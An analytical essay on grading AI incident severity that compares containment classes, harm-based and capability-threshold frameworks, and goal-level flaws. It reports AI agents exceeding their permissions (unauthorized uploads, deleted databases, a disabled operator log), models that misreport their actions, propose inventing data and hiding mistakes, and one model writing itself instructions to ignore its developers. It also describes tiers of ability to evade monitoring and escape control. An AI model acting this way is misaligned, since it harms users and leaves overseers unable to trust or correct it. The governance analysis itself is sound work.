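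Gruetzemacher's scheme grades an incident by the containment it requires, so an incident team can use it to decide what to switch off, which the other two schemes don't allow. In Class 0, the developer can stop the system without outside help, and the disruption is limited to a single data center. Class 1 requires wider restrictions, such as shutting down computing clusters or parts of a network. Class 2 requires an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. That could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would require extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

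The team also has to decide whether the incident is accidental or adversarial. If trading agents are driving each other into a crash, an automatic circuit breaker can separate them, and the market can reopen once someone has fixed the cause. If an AI is working against the people trying to stop it, the restrictions should stay in place until the team has verified that no copies remain, because a hidden copy could start again as soon as the team lifts them.

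These classes would be a poor way to rank harm. An AI that had killed 100 people but ran in one data center might need only Class 0 containment, because its developer could turn it off. The classes also help only after someone has recognized the incident and found the system, which took OpenAI nine days in the Hugging Face case. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification to others.

The agent that switched off its operators' log would rank near the bottom of all three schemes. It would be a Deviation because it harmed nobody, Level 1 because it acted during a test, and Class 0 because its operators could still stop it. These grades describe the event fairly, but they give a regulator little idea of what the same flaw might do in a more capable agent with wider permissions.

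## Whether the kind of flaw and the system's capability should change its grade

A regulator who thinks the log-disabling agent deserves more than a low grade could base the grade on the harm that could plausibly follow, the kind of flaw, or the system's capability and access, rather than on the harm done. Each choice would change which flaws rank highest.

### Harm that has happened and harm that could

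The great advantage of counting harm already done is that other people can check the count, whatever they think about where AI is heading. But harm depends partly on luck. In October 2025, an OpenAI model working on a question about lakes uploaded a file to a public website without asking, so that it would have something to cite. Publishing a list of lakes is harmless, but the same flaw in an agent handling medical records could expose thousands of patients. Rules based on harm can also miss events. The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that agents filling a German wiki with messages didn't fit clearly into either category.

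Grading by plausible harm would cover both cases. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by experts from companies, universities and public bodies, judges potential harm by how far it could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. An assessor can consider all three before any harm occurs.

But almost any flaw could lead to disaster if the assessor imagines enough steps in between, and the World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds. Assessors can limit the guesswork by writing down each step between the flaw and the harm and checking which steps have already happened somewhere. For the upload, the next step would be an agent publishing something that belongs to a user, and this has happened. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI found more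 than 50 cases in which its agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing sites. A leak of private data is therefore a plausible result of this flaw, while a collapse of the health system would need many more steps for which there is no such evidence.

### Ranking goal-level flaws higher

A flaw in an AI's goals may deserve a higher grade because it can remain after any single failure is fixed. If an agent deletes a file because of a typo in a path, correcting the path solves the problem. But if an agent breaks rules to raise its score, it still has the same reason to look for another way to do so after one is blocked.

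OpenAI now sorts some of its incidents this way. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports of six incidents, including the upload about lakes. Any employee can flag a suspected case, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI promises to publish ready cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving outsiders take longer. Under the framework, OpenAI favors disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain, so a case can qualify without having harmed anyone.

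In one of the six cases OpenAI disclosed, agents working together on a spreadsheet could not open each other's files, so they uploaded it to a public hosting service despite instructions to use only local files. OpenAI's monitoring now assigns such uploads the highest priority, P0, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. That priority seems to depend more on the boundary the agents crossed than on any damage.

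The kind of flaw is a poor guide to its severity, however. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin had a goal-level flaw but could harm nobody. Health-care software that underrated the needs of Black patients may have harmed millions, though its flaw was a type of bias. A rule that always put goal-level flaws first would rank the CoinRun agent's flaw as more severe than the software's. The kind of flaw should therefore adjust a grade by an amount that depends on what the system can do.

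### Thresholds for what a model can do

AI developers mostly grade capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the policy's two capability levels. A model with *High* capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with *Critical* capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development.

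Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems by itself, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

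This did not require anyone to find a flaw in Astra. OpenAI's stricter monitoring doesn't depend on finding a flaw either, since it applies to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

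A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its obligations under California law and the EU code. It has three tiers for loss of control:

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks with many steps, but below the level of human experts | Deceives only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting |
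| 2 | Match a human expert on long, complex tasks, though it may still have relative strengths and weaknesses | Can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects and work alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

Tier 2 explicitly allows for uneven ability, so OpenAI does not assume that only a model without weaknesses can put human control at risk. The company calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

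The tiers describe what a model could do, regardless of what it tends to do. One example of Tier 2 is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". A perfectly obedient model could therefore reach Tier 3, while one that broke rules constantly but clumsily could stay in Tier 1. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 policy, notes that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Whether a model with the wrong goals triggered those safeguards therefore depended on how well it could hack. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the policy, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

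Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both call for stronger protections when a model passes a capability threshold, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and Anthropic has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons and for automating AI research. The World Internet Conference groups the two with OpenAI's and Meta's policies as frameworks that classify risks through model capabilities, safety assessments and capability thresholds.

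These commitments are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. On loss of control, most policies described open research questions instead of the protective measures the reviewers wanted. Some policies have changed since, so the scores may be out of date.

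The strongest argument for grading capability by itself comes from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They propose that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set limit. If they are right, a very capable model needs a high severity grade even when nobody can identify a flaw in it.

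Capability is also easier to test than goals, though still hard. OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published.

A more basic problem is that every flaw in a model would get the same grade, because the grade applies to the model as a whole. A company could use it to decide how careful to be with GPT-6 Astra overall, but not which of Astra's flaws to fix first. It helps a little to consider the model's access too, since the same flaw can matter more in one deployment than in another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checking at each stage whether the protections are enough for "the model's capabilities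 and access". During training, models have no live internet connection. Models used inside the company may have access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same policy.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

A flaw did lead OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned launch in ChatGPT and the company's coding product, Codex. Citing a Wall Street Journal article, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

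The model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to keep working through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. Training an agent not to give up could easily encourage it to exceed that scope. That may have happened here, but OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause. It intended to keep the same underlying model and train it further with rewards for the right behavior.

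OpenAI's stated reasons for the decision concern how the model behaved in tests. Past harm does not explain the decision, and neither does a capability threshold, since the company had already released GPT-6 Astra after being unable to rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI therefore takes the kind of flaw into account in practice, although this is not part of its thresholds. It is less clear how bad the flaw had to be. Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", without saying where the bar is or whether the same bar will apply to the next model.

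### Three flaws compared

Consider three flaws:

- A hiring tool screens 100,000 applicants, of whom 10,000 belong to one group, and wrongly rejects 2,000 of that group.
- A coding agent deletes a company's live database, as Replit's did.
- An agent uploads a harmless file to a public website without permission to get a better score on a test.

The grades below are approximate, because none of the schemes was designed for all three:

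| Flaw | Harm done | Controllability | Apollo's degree | OECD term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | 2,000 people lose a chance at a job | C2, if the employer compares results by group | Deviation | Incident, or serious incident if the harm to rights is serious |
| Agent that deletes a database | One company loses its live data | C3 | Deviation | Incident |
| Agent that uploads a file | None | C3 | Deviation | Hazard, or serious hazard if it could reach sensitive data |

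The hiring tool ranks as the most severe by harm done, and the upload as the least. The two agents rank as more severe than the hiring tool by controllability, because a deletion or upload can be over in seconds while the rejections build up over weeks. An employer who compared the groups after the first 10,000 applications would find about 200 wrongful rejections and could prevent the other 1,800. If the employer never makes that comparison, the hiring tool is also C3, and the agents no longer rank above it.

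Controllability also depends on the safeguards around a system. After the deletion, the platform separated developers' test databases from the live ones, the World Internet Conference reports, so the same mistake would now probably destroy only test data. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to IT之家. The weaker point is the delay in noticing a problem. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and an unauthorized upload would be long finished by then.

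Apollo's degrees do not separate the flaws. If each wrongly rejected applicant lost $50,000, the total would be $100 million, far below the $1.4 billion at which Bounded loss of control begins. Each applicant would have to lose $700,000 for the total to reach that threshold. The employer also never lost control of the hiring tool, so that degree hardly applies.

In a later case, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases. The OECD's automated monitor labeled this an incident because the harm was real and significant (OECD, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026). The upload is only a hazard. The OECD terms do not rank hazards against incidents, so the regulator has to decide which of the two agents comes first.

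Suppose the third agent is much more capable and works in a hospital, with access to patients' records and the internet. It has still harmed nobody, and it is still C3 and a Deviation. Only its OECD term changes, from hazard to serious hazard. Yet most people would want someone to look at this agent before it uploads anything else. Greater capability would not make a hiring tool more dangerous in the same way, although a tool that screened more applicants would do more harm.

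A simple solution would be to grade each flaw twice, once as testers found it and once as it would be in the most capable system the company plans to deploy, with the widest access it plans to allow. The two grades would be similar for the hiring tool and far apart for the uploading agent. A large gap would be a good reason to fix the flaw before expanding the agent's permissions.

### Grading goals that nobody can see

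Critics can object that nobody observes a system's goals, so grading flaws by them can lead to guesswork. In the spreadsheet case, one assessor might conclude that the agents wanted to finish no matter what, but OpenAI found that a faulty file system had contributed, which makes the case look more like a clumsy workaround. Companies would also have an incentive to describe goal-level flaws as ordinary bugs, and their critics would have the opposite incentive.

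Assessors can avoid much of this by grading behavior that anyone with the records can check. Repetition across settings, concealment and resistance to correction are especially useful signs.

GPT-6 Astra repeatedly took the same unauthorized action in UK AISI's tests. It completed a simulated attack on software that its target relied on in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes continued after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. It also sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its scope and took it anyway, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. But the tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The tests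 also covered only one type of task, and the same behavior in another, such as bookkeeping, would be stronger evidence of a goal that carries over between tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed clear signs of concealment in training. During long tasks, the model writes summaries that it later uses to continue its work. In one summary, an agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible figures and telling the user only if asked. Mediafax reports that monitoring found instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct in 2.15% of Sol's summaries, about eight times the 0.27% rate for GPT-6 Astra. In UK AISI's tests, however, Astra exceeded its scope almost five times as often as Sol. A single score for "bad goals" would not show this difference, so assessors should record each sign separately.

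Resistance to correction is probably the most serious sign, but one instance may mean little. An unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions into its own summaries to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries, called the behavior extremely rare, and saw no obvious way it earned the model more reward. The behavior could be an early sign of a model working against its developers or just a strange malfunction. More tests could help tell which, for example by checking whether a model that writes such an instruction then disobeys a correction.

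ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes OpenAI's warning that its six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. The signs are also less reliable in more capable models, because a model in OpenAI's second or third tier could conceal them. A regulator can reasonably raise a grade when the signs are present, but their absence is a much weaker reason to lower the grade of a model that can evade monitoring.

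### Keeping present discrimination in view

Ranking flaws on a single scale of expected harm could push discrimination to the bottom of every list. A flaw with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. It would rank above almost any discriminatory hiring filter, even if someone had made up the probability.

Developers' frameworks go further and leave out most discrimination. OpenAI's main categories cover only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Biased hiring is usually neither new nor instantaneous, and an employer can often correct it. These criteria make sense for a policy about catastrophes, but a regulator who used them to rank AI flaws in general would never address the harm to the 2,000 rejected applicants.

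Rating urgency and potential consequences separately, as the World Internet Conference does, is better than lowering the uploading agent's grade. Urgency depends on the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. If urgency is high but each harm is fairly local, the first task is to contain the spread. If the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release and keep the means to shut the system down.

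On these scales, the hiring tool needs action now because people are losing chances at jobs. The hospital agent needs testing before anyone gives it more access. Both flaws can get attention without a decision about which is worse.

But discrimination could still get too little attention under separate scales. The World Internet Conference places unequal opportunity among social and structural risks, which it rates as having caused limited harm so far. A regulator who applied that rating to the whole category could overlook a filter that is rejecting thousands of people. Each flaw should therefore get its own urgency score, as the conference's advice to judge risks in context implies.

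A regulator with only one team of auditors could reserve a fixed share of the team's time for flaws that are already harming people, so that frightening but uncertain scenarios don't take up all of it. Alternatively, separate bodies could handle current harms and uncertain threats. Employment regulators know how to compare rejection rates between groups, while an AI safety institute is better equipped to test whether an agent will cross a boundary when nobody seems to be watching.
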